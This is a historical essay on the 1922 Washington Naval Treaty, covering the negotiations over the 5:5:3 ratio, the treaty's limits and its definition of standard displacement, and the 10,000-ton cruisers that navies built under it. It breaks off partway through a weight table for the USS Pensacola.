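# The Washington Naval Treaty's tonnage limits and the warships built to fit them

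## The naval race after 1918 and how navies measured a warship

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies. The treaty capped the displacement of warships (their weight) and the calibre of their guns (the inner width of the barrel). Under those caps, the five navies almost stopped building battleships. They also built cruisers to the exact maximum, designed other ships around the treaty's definitions, and in several cases lied about their ships' weight. The system broke down in the later 1930s.

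### Ship types and the competition for weight

A battleship carried the heaviest guns and thickest armour of any warship and was built to fight other battleships. A battlecruiser had guns of the same size but thinner armour, and used the weight saved for engines, so that it could scout ahead of the fleet and chase down weaker ships. Navies called both types capital ships. Admirals in Washington, London and Tokyo had all read Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer and historian who taught that whoever wins the decisive battle between the main fleets commands the sea. They therefore judged a navy first by its capital ships.

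Cruisers were fast and could stay at sea for a long time. They scouted, guarded merchant shipping and hunted the enemy's. Destroyers were smaller and faster than cruisers, and they attacked with torpedoes and screened the big ships against other torpedo craft. Submarines had sunk so much merchant shipping in the First World War that Britain wanted to abolish them. Aircraft carriers, which launched and landed aeroplanes on a flat deck, were still experimental in 1921.

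A floating ship pushes aside its own weight of water, so naval architects can work out the weight from the shape of the hull and the depth at which it floats. They call the result displacement and give it in tons (here always the long ton of 2,240 pounds). It is a sum:

displacement = hull + armour + guns and ammunition + engines + fuel + crew and stores

When a warship's total tonnage is fixed, every ton a designer adds to armour has to come out of something else. The engine power needed to drive a given hull rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so going from 23 knots to 30 takes more than twice the power. A shell's weight rises roughly with the cube of its calibre, so a 16-inch shell weighs about eight times as much as an 8-inch shell of the same proportions. Calibre was therefore a fair guide to what a gun could do. A larger calibre also means a larger gun and turret, with more armour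 around them. Longer range adds weight too, because the ship has to carry more fuel.

Japanese designs of the period show the trade-off between speed, armour and displacement. The battleship *Ise*, begun in 1915, displaced about 31,000 tons, made 23 knots and had a 12-inch belt of side armour. For the *Amagi* class of battlecruisers, designers wanted 30 knots. This required about three times the engine power, and even with the belt cut to just under 10 inches, the ship displaced more than 40,000 tons. The *Kii* class that followed kept the same engines and the same ten 16-inch guns, but thickening the belt by less than two inches and the deck by less than one added about 1,300 tons and reduced speed by a quarter of a knot. Increasing speed, armour and firepower together required a bigger ship, and by 1921 Japanese designers were planning one of nearly 47,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

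### The building programmes, 1916 to 1921

The American programme came first, in August 1916, when Congress authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers. John Maurer, in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), explains that President Woodrow Wilson wanted a fleet at least equal to Britain's for leverage in the peace settlement, and that American planners also wanted superiority over Japan in the Pacific. By November 1921 the yards had finished one of the sixteen ships. The government had spent over $330 million on the other fifteen, some of which were more than 80 per cent complete.

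Japan responded with the "eight-eight" fleet, a plan for eight modern battleships and eight modern battlecruisers. The navy had wanted this fleet since 1907, but the Diet, Japan's parliament, did not agree to pay for all of it until 1920, with completion due in 1927. By late 1921 one of the sixteen ships was in service and another was nearly ready. Six more were on the slipways or had material waiting for them, and the remaining eight were still only planned.

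Japan's naval budget rose nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921 (Costlow, *Five Arms Control Lessons*, 2022). When the Diet passed the 1921–22 budget, which gave about half the national revenue to the army and navy, it attached a warning that public discipline was deteriorating because people found it hard to make a living (Auckland Star, *Japan's Big Fleet*, 1921). The draft for the following year set aside 32 per cent for the navy and 18 per cent for the army, and the government admitted that it might not be able to raise the money (New Zealand Times, *Japanese Finance*, 1921). In 1924–25, with the treaty in force, naval spending came to about 15 per cent of national expenditure in Japan and 7 per cent in Britain, the minister in charge of the British navy told Parliament (Hansard, 1925).

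Britain ended the war with the largest fleet in the world and then stopped building. It cancelled three sister ships of the battlecruiser *Hood*, partly in the hope that the Americans would slow down in return, but they did not. Over the winter of 1920–21 the Cabinet reluctantly accepted that it would have to compete by building at least eight new capital ships, and perhaps twelve. By November 1921 it had spent money on the first four, of about 43,000 tons each, but no yard had laid a keel.

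Britain, the United States and Japan all had reasons to want an end to the naval race. Britain owed American lenders a huge war debt, and the Admiralty projected that the United States would win an all-out race. Admiral Jellicoe, sent around the Empire in 1919 to survey its naval needs, wanted sixteen capital ships in the Pacific alone, which would cost £14 million a year to run. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, feared a repeat of the tension that naval rivalry with Germany had caused before 1914. In the United States, a post-war recession had made military spending unpopular, and *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) describes how the new president, Warren Harding, saw political advantage in arms limitation. Harding had called for "a big navy" as recently as December 1920. In Japan, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and architect of the eight-eight plan,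 had already stopped believing in the plan. He told a Diet committee in February 1919 that Japan was not up to a contest with the United States.

Historians and analysts disagree about how much the conference changed. Costlow argues that arms control mostly ratifies what governments have already decided, and points to British budget cuts, a thrifty Congress and Kato's remark that "there was no chance of building an eight-eight fleet". Maurer replies that no one expected a halt. The US Navy's General Board insisted on finishing the 1916 ships, Britain planned on new construction under any agreement, and the Japanese navy was considering a trimmed "eight-six" or "eight-four" fleet. Lloyd George had also failed twice in 1919 to reach a deal with Washington. There is good evidence that governments were reluctant to pay for a full race, but they could still have carried on a large and expensive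 build-up at a slower pace. Maurer seems right that the depth of the cuts depended heavily on how the Americans opened the conference.

### Hughes names the ships

Charles Evans Hughes, Harding's secretary of state, chaired the conference. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) quotes a historian who says Hughes had worked out a full plan for cutting battleship tonnage, kept the American admirals on his side without letting them take control, and told the other delegations nothing beforehand. The delegates expected generalities when Hughes spoke on 12 November 1921, after Harding's welcome. Instead, he told them that competition could not be regulated and that the way to end it was "to end it now". The speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), proposed that nobody should build a new capital ship for at least ten years. Hughes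 then listed what each of the three largest navies should destroy or abandon.

| | New ships given up | Their tonnage when complete | Older ships scrapped | Their tonnage | Capital ships kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 227,740 | 18 |
| Great Britain | 4 | 172,000 | 19 | 411,375 | 22 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,100 | 10 | 159,828 | 10 |

Japan would also drop the eight ships it had not started, but Hughes left these out of his total of 1,878,043 tons. The Tampa Times gave the number of ships as 66, which evidently omits the four British ships that had not been started, although the tonnage includes them. The proposal also slightly overstated the cuts, because Britain had already scrapped some of the nineteen old ships on its list. The United States would make the largest sacrifice, giving up fifteen modern ships, many of them well advanced, that would have made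 its battle fleet the strongest in the world.

The Spectator (1921) wrote that Hughes's proposal startled everybody who heard it, and noted that it was new in beginning with the ships. Diplomats would normally have argued through the political disputes first and then tried to fit their armaments to the result, though there would probably have been no result.

### The bargaining over the ratio

After the ten-year holiday, navies could replace old capital ships up to a fixed total. Hughes proposed 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3, or 10:10:6 as the negotiators usually put it. He based the ratio on existing strength, including work already done on unfinished ships. When the Japanese objected, the American side answered in a State Department telegram that the true figure on this basis was nearer 10 to 5, and that 10 to 6 was already "very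 liberal". The Americans added that if delegates argued from national needs instead, they would be back to competitive building. This was a shrewd argument, because any country can make a case that it needs more ships, whereas existing ships were a matter of record, though how to credit a half-built one was open to argument.

Since 1907, the Japanese navy had wanted a fleet 70 per cent as strong as the American fleet. Sadao Asada, the historian of that navy, explains the reasoning in Goldstein and Maurer. Japanese and American planners both thought that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be about 50 per cent stronger than the defender's. If Japan had 70 per cent of American strength, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, just short of that margin. At 60 per cent, it would be 1.67 times as strong, comfortably over the margin. Japanese officers held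 stubbornly to 70 per cent because, on these assumptions, Japan could expect to win a war at that ratio and lose one at 60 per cent.

It also split the Japanese delegation. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, its chief naval expert, argued that a sovereign state was entitled to full equality and that 70 per cent was already a concession. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the delegation, thought that national defence essentially meant avoiding war with the United States, and that Japan, with a fraction of American industry, gained by holding the Americans to any ratio. He consulted Tokyo over a private channel, while Kato Kanji secretly cabled his dissent to the Naval General Staff. The navy's leaders in Tokyo replied that they considered 70 per cent mandatory but the success of the conference imperative, and that they would accept less because Japan could not match the United States ship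 for ship.

American officials were reading some of this traffic. Herbert Yardley ran the Cipher Bureau, a small codebreaking office in New York that the State Department and the army paid for. It had broken the Japanese diplomatic code shortly before the conference, and over a few months its staff deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages, according to the U.S. Army. Hughes's delegation learned from these messages that Japan would settle for less tonnage than its negotiators were asking for. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, credits the bureau with helping the United States out-negotiate Japan.

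Knowing Japan's instructions made it much easier for Hughes to hold out for the 10:6 ratio, which he got. The decrypts probably spared him a concession, perhaps to something between 60 and 70 per cent, but they do not explain why Japan signed. On Asada's account, Kato Tomosaburo decided as soon as he heard the opening speech that Japan had no choice but to accept, and the reasons he gave were about money and industry.

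In return for Japan accepting the lower figure, the Americans agreed not to fortify the Philippines and Guam any further. Kato Tomosaburo thought those bases mattered more than a few points of ratio, since without them an American fleet would struggle to operate in Japanese waters. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new 16-inch-gun battleship on Hughes's scrapping list. Its yards had hurried the ship towards completion, and schoolchildren had helped to pay for it. The Australian and N.Z. Cable Association's *Disarmament* (1921) reported in mid-December that Hughes, Kato and Arthur Balfour, the British delegate, had settled the point after a long meeting. To balance the *Mutsu*, the United States would finish two more battleships and Britain would build two new ones. The totals rose to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, with the ratio unchanged.

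France asked for as much tonnage as Japan and objected to parity with Italy. It had no large building programme to bargain with, and France and Italy were each limited to 175,000 tons. Kato Kanji never accepted Japan's limit of 60 per cent. On the day Japan agreed to it, he was seen in tears, shouting that war with America had begun. Officers who shared his view later helped to end the treaty system.

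### Why tonnage

Hughes told the conference that his naval experts considered capital-ship tonnage a fair measure of the relative strength of navies, because a navy's smaller ships should be in reasonable proportion to it. He applied the same 10:10:6 ratio to the smaller ships, proposing 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers for the United States, the same for Britain, and 270,000 tons for Japan, with separate allowances for submarines and carriers.

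Tonnage had practical advantages over the alternatives. A limit on the number of ships would have rewarded whoever built the largest, and a limit on spending would have required comparing yen with dollars and Japanese shipyard wages with American ones. Tonnage could be added up across a fleet of very different ships. Because guns, armour, engines and fuel all had to share a ship's tonnage, a cap limited them all without requiring the powers to agree on a design. Practicality also mattered to the American planners when they proposed no limit on naval aircraft. They reasoned that a navy could readily adapt commercial aircraft, which would have made any count meaningless.

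People at the time knew, however, that equal tonnage did not mean equal fighting strength. Admiral Beatty, the professional head of the British navy, objected to the ten-year holiday for this reason. Most of Britain's battleships predated the lessons of the war, and he feared that newer American and Japanese ships would outclass them regardless of total tonnage. A limit on total tonnage also left each navy free to use its allowance on a few enormous ships. Hughes's plan therefore limited individual ships as well. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, which was less than the *Hood*, and no new cruiser could carry guns larger than 8 inches.

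## What the 1922 treaty limited and how it counted a ton

The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922, and it came into force on 17 August 1923, once all five had ratified it. The official British text, HM Stationery Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), has 24 articles and a long middle chapter of ship lists, scrapping rules and definitions. The limits applied to what navies prepared in peacetime. Sir John Salmond, the judge who signed for New Zealand, told his government in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922) that the treaty's main importance was financial, and that a state at war could still fight with whatever it could afford.

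### Totals and ceilings

| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers | Other warships |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, total | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons | no limit |
| British Empire, total | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons | no limit |
| Japan, total | 315,000 tons | 81,000 tons | no limit |
| France, total | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons | no limit |
| Italy, total | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons | no limit |
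| Largest single ship | 35,000 tons | 27,000 tons (33,000 for up to two) | 10,000 tons |
| Largest gun | 16 inches | 8 inches | 8 inches |

The capital-ship totals all divide exactly by 35,000 tons, the largest size allowed for one ship, giving fifteen such ships each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. The negotiators evidently expected navies to build to the ceiling, because the replacement tables for the three larger navies list every future ship at 35,000 tons. France and Italy reserved the right to divide their tonnage among a larger number of smaller ships. The American navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, had proposed much higher totals of 1,000,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan, according to Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991).

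The delegates settled the carrier totals on 30 December 1921, at a session reported in the Auckland Star's *Cruiser Maximum* (1922). The original proposal gave Italy enough tonnage for one carrier, and the Italian delegate asked for two, so that one could always be in commission. France wanted three ships of 20,000 tons, including one for the colonies. Japan asked for 81,000 tons, enough for three ships of 27,000, and the British and American totals each allowed five ships of that size. Hughes remarked that the requests reflected the capital-ship ratio. This was exactly true of Japan, but France and Italy received 44 per cent of the American figure in carriers, against 33 per cent in capital ships. The conference could easily be generous because carriers were still experimental, as the British navy minister Lord Lee reminded the meeting. Article VIII classed every carrier then built or building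 as experimental, and let navies replace those ships whenever they wished instead of waiting twenty years.

Carriers needed their own category because they were clearly going to exceed 10,000 tons. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), from the naval history blog Naval Gazing, explains the limits on carriers' guns as a precaution against someone building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier. A carrier could have at most ten guns larger than 6 inches, apart from anti-aircraft guns, and none larger than 8 inches. Article IX also let each navy build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons, with no more than eight of the larger guns. To save money, a navy could convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap, as the American and Japanese navies both did.

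The 10,000-ton limit on all other warships also separated them from capital ships. Article XI barred any warship above that size unless it was a capital ship or a carrier. The treaty's definitions made any new warship other than a carrier a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons or had a gun larger than 8 inches. A navy that wanted a 12,000-ton cruiser would have had to count it against its capital ship tonnage, and for most of the 1920s could not have started building it.

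Several articles closed loopholes in the limits. Shipyards in the five countries could not build a larger warship for a foreign customer than their own navies could have, and a navy could not sell or give its warships to another. A government at war could not take over a warship that its yards were building for another country. Merchant ships were a harder problem. French delegates wanted a definition that would stop large, fast liners from becoming cruisers when war broke out, and American officers had a similar worry because they believed Britain had a five-to-one lead in large ships suitable for conversion. Article XIV banned peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, except for strengthening decks to take 6-inch guns, but did nothing about the British lead.

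### The building holiday and the ships by name

The treaty named every existing capital ship that each navy could keep: 22 for Britain, 18 for the United States, and ten each for Japan, France and Italy. Britain kept the *Hood*, listed at 41,200 tons, although the treaty allowed no new ship of that size. The British, French and Italian fleets all began above their totals, which was lawful because Article IV capped only "replacement tonnage", the tonnage each navy would have once new ships had replaced old ones.

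No navy could begin replacing its capital ships until 12 November 1931, ten years to the day after Hughes's speech. From then on, it could replace a capital ship twenty years after that ship's completion and lay the new keel up to three years earlier. Tables listed the replacements year by year until 1942 and divided ships into those from before and after the Battle of Jutland, the war's main fleet action, in 1916. By 1942 every American, British and Japanese capital ship would be from after Jutland. A navy that lost a ship by accident, however, could replace it at once.

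The holiday had three exceptions. The United States could finish two battleships already under construction. France and Italy, whose fleets were old, could each lay down a 35,000-ton ship in 1927 and another in 1929, though neither did. Britain could start two new ships immediately, an exception that came out of the bargaining over the *Mutsu*. According to the naval history website Navy General Board, Balfour offered on 14 December 1921 to scrap four *King George V*-class battleships in return. Britain had only three of them, so a similar ship, the *Thunderer*, became the fourth. Hughes pressed Britain to scrap the battlecruiser *Tiger* as well, without success, but Balfour had to give up the much larger ships Britain had designed and accept two of 35,000 tons.

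The treaty allowed navies to rebuild an existing capital ship only to protect it against aircraft and submarines, and the changes could add no more than 3,000 tons. In practice this meant thicker decks, or bulges along the hull below the waterline to absorb a torpedo's explosion. With minor exceptions for Britain's *Renown* and for the French and Italian fleets, navies could not alter the side armour or the calibre, number or "general type of mounting" of the main guns. The rule on mountings soon caused an argument. Gunners had learned to hit targets at longer ranges, but the older American ships could not raise their guns far enough to fire at those ranges. American officials at first believed that the rule forbade them to modify the mountings. The British thought that it did not, and the Americans eventually accepted the British reading.

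### Scrapping

Each condemned ship had to be sunk, broken up, or permanently converted into a target, and a navy could keep only one target at a time. Breaking up meant removing all the machinery and armour and all the deck, side and bottom plating. Within six months of the treaty's coming into force, a navy had to make the ship useless for war by removing the guns, ammunition, torpedoes, gun-aiming instruments and wireless. It also had to remove either the conning tower (the armoured post from which officers steered in battle) and all the side armour, or the main engines. It then had another year to finish disposing of the ship. The United States, Britain and Japan could each keep two old ships, disarmed in the same way, for non-combatant use.

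The United States had to dispose of 28 ships immediately, 13 of them unfinished, and two more when the new battleships were ready. Britain gave up 20 finished ships and the four it had planned, and would give up another four later. Japan gave up ten finished and six unfinished ships and abandoned the eight it had not begun. France and Italy had nothing to scrap. Many of the finished ships were near the end of their useful lives, but Britain's *Erin* and *Agincourt* were only seven years old, and the battlecruiser *New Zealand*, a gift from that dominion, was nine.

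The tonnage given up was close to what Hughes first proposed. Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) gives figures from a 1968 study of interwar arms control. The United States gave up 771,000 tons instead of the proposed 846,000, and Japan gave up 415,000 instead of 449,000, a difference that matches the *Mutsu*'s tonnage. Britain's figure rose slightly, from 583,000 to 591,000. These totals include ships that existed only on paper, so they overstate the fighting strength lost.

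### Why cruisers had a ceiling but no total

Hughes also wanted to limit the total tonnage of smaller ships. His plan for 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers for Britain and the United States failed because of a quarrel over submarines. Britain proposed to abolish them, and the other powers refused. France had few battleships and saw submarines as a way to make up for this. Its government would accept no limit below 90,000 tons of submarines and 330,000 tons of other auxiliary ships. The 330,000 tons exceeded the 270,000 that Hughes had offered Japan for cruisers and destroyers together.

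Balfour answered that if other navies kept submarines, Britain would build as many ships as it needed to hunt them. According to Salmond, the argument was that Britain had kept an average of at least three thousand vessels in service against German submarines during the war, though only nine or ten submarines had been at work near its coast at any one time. The Admiralty also wanted about seventy cruisers to patrol the Empire's trade routes. Even at a modest 6,000 tons each, these would have taken 420,000 of Hughes's 450,000 tons and left almost nothing for destroyers.

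The conference dropped the total tonnage limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so the powers could build as many of them as they wanted. When France ratified the treaty in 1923, it added a declaration that the ratios for capital ships and carriers did not reflect the powers' real maritime interests and could not be extended to other types. Salmond also regretted that the treaty did not limit aircraft, which might prove the greatest danger to the battleships it did limit.

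The treaty still had to limit the size and guns of each cruiser, or its limit on battleships would have meant little. The cruiser limits came from the British *Hawkins* class. In 1915 the Admiralty had wanted a cruiser that could chase down German raiders anywhere in the world and cripple one with a single hit. It rejected the 6-inch gun because it lacked range and power, and the 9.2-inch because too few would fit on the hull, and chose seven 7.5-inch guns. The ships came to about 9,800 tons. The treaty rounded both numbers up, to 10,000 tons and 8 inches. Under a much lower limit, Britain would have had to either scrap cruisers that were new or still being built, or keep five that no other navy could match.

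U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) credits the conference with creating the 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruiser as a type. That seems fair for most navies, which had been building smaller, faster ships with 6-inch guns, but cruisers may have been growing anyway. A post in the forum thread *AHC/WI* describes German plans from 1917 for an overseas cruiser of 12,000 tons with eight guns of 6.7 or 7.5 inches, which the Kaiser thought too small. A forum post is weak evidence, and a plan for one large cruiser does not show that five navies would all have designed to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns without the treaty.

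The ceiling on cruiser size was awkward for Britain, as the military history site Weapons and Warfare points out. The Admiralty had kept its freedom to build seventy cruisers, but Britain could not afford seventy of the maximum size.

### What counted as a ton

All these limits depended on an agreed way of measuring a warship's displacement, which changes from day to day as the ship uses up fuel, ammunition and stores. Navies had their own conventions for how much of each to include, and a difference of a few hundred tons could decide whether a cruiser was legal. The negotiators therefore invented a measure called standard displacement, defined in Chapter II, Part 4 of the treaty.

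The definition begins with "the ship complete", so a designer's estimate did not count. The ship had to be "fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea", which included the weight of the crew and the machinery. The definition also included "all armament and ammunition", so a navy could not weigh its ships with the magazines empty and fill them afterwards. Equipment, provisions, and fresh water for the crew counted too.

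Stores counted toward a ship's tonnage if they were "intended to be carried in war". This stopped a navy from declaring a light peacetime load and taking on the rest when fighting began. It also made the tonnage depend on what the navy intended to carry, which only that navy could say.

The definition excludes "fuel or reserve feed water". Feed water is the fresh water that boilers turn into steam, and ships carry a reserve because some of it leaks away. These exclusions were contentious. Naval Gazing explains that the obvious method would have been to weigh every ship with some agreed fraction of its fuel, water, ammunition and provisions aboard. The American delegates objected because their ships needed enough fuel and water for long voyages, and this method would have counted part of that weight. The western Pacific was 5,000 miles or more from the American west coast, and the same treaty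 barred the United States from building new bases in the Philippines or on Guam.

The 10,000-ton limit on cruisers excluded fuel. If it had included fuel, an American cruiser that needed 3,000 tons of it would have had 7,000 left for its hull, engines, guns and armour, while an Italian cruiser that needed only 1,000 tons for the Mediterranean would have had 9,000. Under the actual rule, both had 10,000. The American ship was still at a disadvantage, though a far smaller one, because larger tanks need a larger hull and a ship that is heavier when loaded needs more power to reach the same speed.

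Standard displacement included a ship's crew, ammunition and food but not its fuel, so no ship ever went to sea at that weight. The USS *Pensacola*, the first American cruiser built under the treaty, had a standard displacement of 9,100 tons, below the 10,000-ton limit. Fully loaded, it displaced 11,512 tons, over a quarter more. Most of the extra 2,412 tons was probably fuel, since the *Hawkins*, which gained a similar amount when loaded, had room for 2,380 tons of oil and coal. If the treaty had counted a full load, the *Pensacola*'s designers would have had to remove 1,512 tons.

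Excluding fuel also meant that an observer could not work out a ship's treaty weight from how deep it floated at sea without knowing how much fuel was aboard.

The definition applied only to new ships. Vessels already complete kept the ratings that their own navies had given them, so the conference did not have to reweigh seventy old battleships. The British had rated theirs in "legend" tons, the weight stated in a ship's design papers. On the treaty's figures, Britain would have 558,950 tons once its two new ships had replaced the four older ones. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, British delegates disclosed that their capital ships came to some 604,000 standard tons, about 8 per cent more. Braisted calculates that this put the three largest fleets closer to 6:5:3 than to 5:5:3. Britain had not broken the treaty, which allowed it to keep its old ratings, but the disclosure shocked the American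 delegation, which had come to Geneva to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers and other smaller ships.

### What navies had to report

When a navy replaced a capital ship or carrier, its government had to tell the other four governments promptly which ship was due for replacement, when it had authorised the new one and when it had laid the keel. It also had to report the new ship's standard displacement, waterline length, beam (greatest width) and mean draught (average depth of the hull below the waterline). When the ship was completed, the government reported the completion date and these measurements again.

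The dimensions offered a rough check on the declared weight. Length, beam and draught multiplied together give the volume of a box around the underwater part of the hull. A warship's hull fills between half and two-thirds of that box, and 35 cubic feet of sea water weigh one ton. For a cruiser like the *Pensacola*, 570 feet long at the waterline and 65 feet wide, each extra foot of draught adds roughly 700 tons. Someone hiding excess weight would therefore have to give a false draught too, and draught is harder to judge from a quayside than length or beam.

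The duty to report did not extend to a navy's own cruisers, the largest ships that most of the signatories could freely build in the 1920s. Article XVI did require a full report on "any vessel of war" that a yard built for a country outside the treaty. If a British yard had built a cruiser for Chile, the British government would have had to send its displacement and dimensions to Washington, Tokyo, Paris and Rome, but it would not have had to report an identical cruiser built for the Royal Navy.

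The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect ships, set up no commission to hear complaints, and prescribed no penalty for false reports. Scrapping a battleship by cutting it up or sinking it was hard to fake. But the other powers could judge a new ship's weight only from the building country's report and whatever their attachés and intelligence services could find out, which in the 1930s was not always enough to establish the true figure.

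### Changing the treaty and leaving it

Under Article XXI, a government could ask for a conference if it judged that a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security. The other signatories had to attend, but any amendment needed everyone's agreement. The same article required the United States to call a conference about eight years after the treaty came into force, to consider how technical progress had affected the limits.

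A power at war could suspend most of its treaty obligations until the fighting ended, if the war affected its naval security and it notified the other powers. The others would then consult, and if they failed to agree on temporary changes, each of them could suspend its obligations too. Even then, a condemned ship could not return to service as a warship, and a government at war could not take over warships that its yards were building for other countries. Salmond presumed that these rules also applied to a war between two signatories, though the text was not explicit.

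Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. After that it would continue until two years after one of the powers gave notice to end it. A single notice ended the treaty for all five powers, and they had to meet within a year of that notice, at least a year before the limits expired. To end the treaty at the earliest possible date, a government had to give notice by the end of 1934.

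## Cruisers built to the limit, 1922 to 1930

The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number. Between 1922 and the end of 1930, the five countries and Australia, which ordered its ships from Britain, accounted for fifty new cruisers with 8-inch guns. Designers planned forty-four of them to displace the full 10,000 tons.

| | 8-inch cruisers laid down, 1922–1930 | Classes |
|---|---|---|
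| British Empire | 15 | seven *Kent* (two for Australia), four *London*, two *Norfolk*, *York*, *Exeter* |
| Japan | 12 | two *Furutaka*, two *Aoba*, four *Myoko*, four *Takao* |
| United States | 11 | two *Pensacola*, six *Northampton*, two *Portland*, one *New Orleans* |
| France | 6 | two *Duquesne*, four *Suffren* |
| Italy | 6 | two *Trento*, three *Zara*, *Bolzano* |

Japan laid its first keels in 1922, Britain and France in 1924, and Italy in 1925. The United States came last, in October 1926. Congress had authorised eight cruisers in December 1924, once it had evidence that other navies were prepared to start a race. In 1928, the British navy minister told Parliament that the Empire had completed seven 10,000-ton cruisers and was building six more, while the United States had eight under construction and none finished (Hansard (1928)).

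### Why the maximum became the standard

A cruiser served for about twenty years and might meet any other cruiser in that time. An 8-inch shell weighs more than twice as much as a 6-inch shell and does its damage at longer range, so a captain with 6-inch guns who met a treaty cruiser would have to close the distance under fire or run away. Designers had worried about this before 1922, but they hadn't known how large a rival's next ship would be. Under the treaty, they knew that no lawful foreign cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons, and that a navy that built smaller ships could expect to meet bigger ones. *Historical Review of Cruiser Characteristics, Roles and Missions* (Sims, Bosworth and colleagues, 2005), a study for the US Navy, concludes that the limit became a minimum for cruiser designs as well as a maximum.

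The lack of a limit on total cruiser tonnage also encouraged navies to build large cruisers. Under a fixed total, each large ship would have left less tonnage for others. Without one, a larger ship only cost more money, though the sums were considerable. A 10,000-ton cruiser cost £2.14 million to build and £215,000 a year to run, according to figures the navy minister gave in Hansard's *Naval Armaments Conference*. At that size, the seventy cruisers the Admiralty wanted would have cost about £150 million to build. Running them would have cost another £15 million a year, slightly more than running the sixteen capital ships Jellicoe had wanted for the Pacific.

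Jellicoe argued in *New Cruisers* (Dunstan Times, 1927) that the limit had made nearly every British cruiser obsolete at one stroke and had forced a standard of 10,000 tons on all future ones, and he wanted it lowered.

American officers needed less persuading, because by the time of the conference they had spent two years sketching 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns and had decided that nothing smaller was worth building for the Pacific. The treaty also gave them a new use for such ships. In the First World War, navies had sent old battleships and armoured cruisers on risky tasks such as escorting convoys and shelling coasts. Most of those ships had now been scrapped, and an admiral would hesitate to risk one of the few remaining battleships. Sims and colleagues describe the 8-inch cruiser as a kind of junior capital ship that took over these tasks.

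Even so, officers doubted the type's value. The 1931 article on treaty cruisers from the U.S. Naval Institute argued that they were too slow to catch the fastest light cruisers and too weak to survive near a line of battleships. A 6-inch gun could fire two or three times as fast as an 8-inch gun, so a light cruiser that got close enough might win. The best use the article found for treaty cruisers was hunting other cruisers and aircraft carriers. It concluded that the US Navy felt obliged to have them because they were the most powerful ships the treaty allowed in their class "and because others have them". This is good evidence that rivalry mattered more than usefulness, since the writer belonged to the navy that had wanted large cruisers most.

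A few designers tried smaller ships. Japan's first 8-inch cruisers were meant to displace 7,100 tons but came out much heavier. Britain planned a cheaper cruiser of about 8,250 tons with six guns instead of eight. The 1929 estimates were £1.8 million for the smaller type and £2.18 million for the larger, so six of the smaller ships would have cost slightly less than five of the larger. This appealed to a navy that had the whole Empire to patrol, but Britain built only two, the *York* and the *Exeter*, before spending cuts and the negotiations over cruisers stopped the programme.

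### Cruisers before and after the treaty

Before the First World War, an average cruiser displaced less than 5,000 tons and carried a few 6-inch guns. The British *Arethusa*, completed in 1914, displaced 3,530 tons and had two 6-inch guns and six 4-inch guns. The American *Omaha* class, begun before the conference, displaced about 7,100 tons and had twelve 6-inch guns. The French *Duguay-Trouin* class of 1922 displaced 7,250 tons and had eight 6.1-inch guns. The *Hawkins* class was much larger, at about 9,750 tons. The treaty cruisers were about twice the size of a typical pre-war cruiser and about a third larger than most of the cruisers navies were building just before they signed the treaty.

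Archibald Hurd, a British naval journalist, disputed this comparison in the article that reported Jellicoe's complaint. In 1914 the Royal Navy had 38 large cruisers averaging more than 11,000 tons, and the biggest reached 14,600 tons with 9.2-inch guns. The treaty banned all such ships. Hurd thought navies would obviously have built cruisers larger than 10,000 tons without it. He also counted 289 cruisers built or being built worldwide in 1914, but only 185 built, being built or planned in 1926. The British total fell from 127 to 62.

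Hurd's figures are a useful check on talk of a cruiser race, but the big ships he had in mind were armoured cruisers. Navies had stopped building those before the war, because battlecruisers could catch and destroy them, and had built small, fast light cruisers from then on. Much of the fall in numbers came from scrapping old ships and from Germany's defeat. Over the same years the American total rose from 25 to 37 and the Japanese from 23 to 39.

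A better argument for Hurd's side is that light cruisers had been growing rapidly without any treaty. The U.S. Naval Institute (1939) compared two American cruisers named *Detroit*. The first displaced 2,089 tons and carried ten 5-inch guns. Its successor, a ship of the *Omaha* class, displaced 7,050 tons and carried ten 6-inch guns. Cruisers might well have reached 10,000 tons eventually, though probably not in five navies within four years of each other.

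### Where the tons went

For the first time, designers had to account closely for the weight of everything in a ship. American designers had made little effort to save weight before the treaty, but now they drew up tables of component weights for each sketch. One sketch, in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Light Cruiser ... "Sketch A" ... November 16, 1923* (2008), shows a ship with twelve 8-inch guns and a speed of 34 knots. Its only armour was light plating around the conning tower, yet it was still too heavy and too expensive. It came to 11,500 tons at "normal" displacement, which included some of the fuel.

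The navy settled on ten guns and 32.5 knots for the *Pensacola*. The weight budget below is estimated from the ship's published specifications and typical machinery and turret weights of the period, so any line could be off by a hundred tons or more.

| Part of the *Pensacola* | Approximate weight | How estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Hull and fittings | 4,200 tons | what remains after the other items |
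| Machinery | 2,150 tons | 107,000 horsepower at 45 pounds each |
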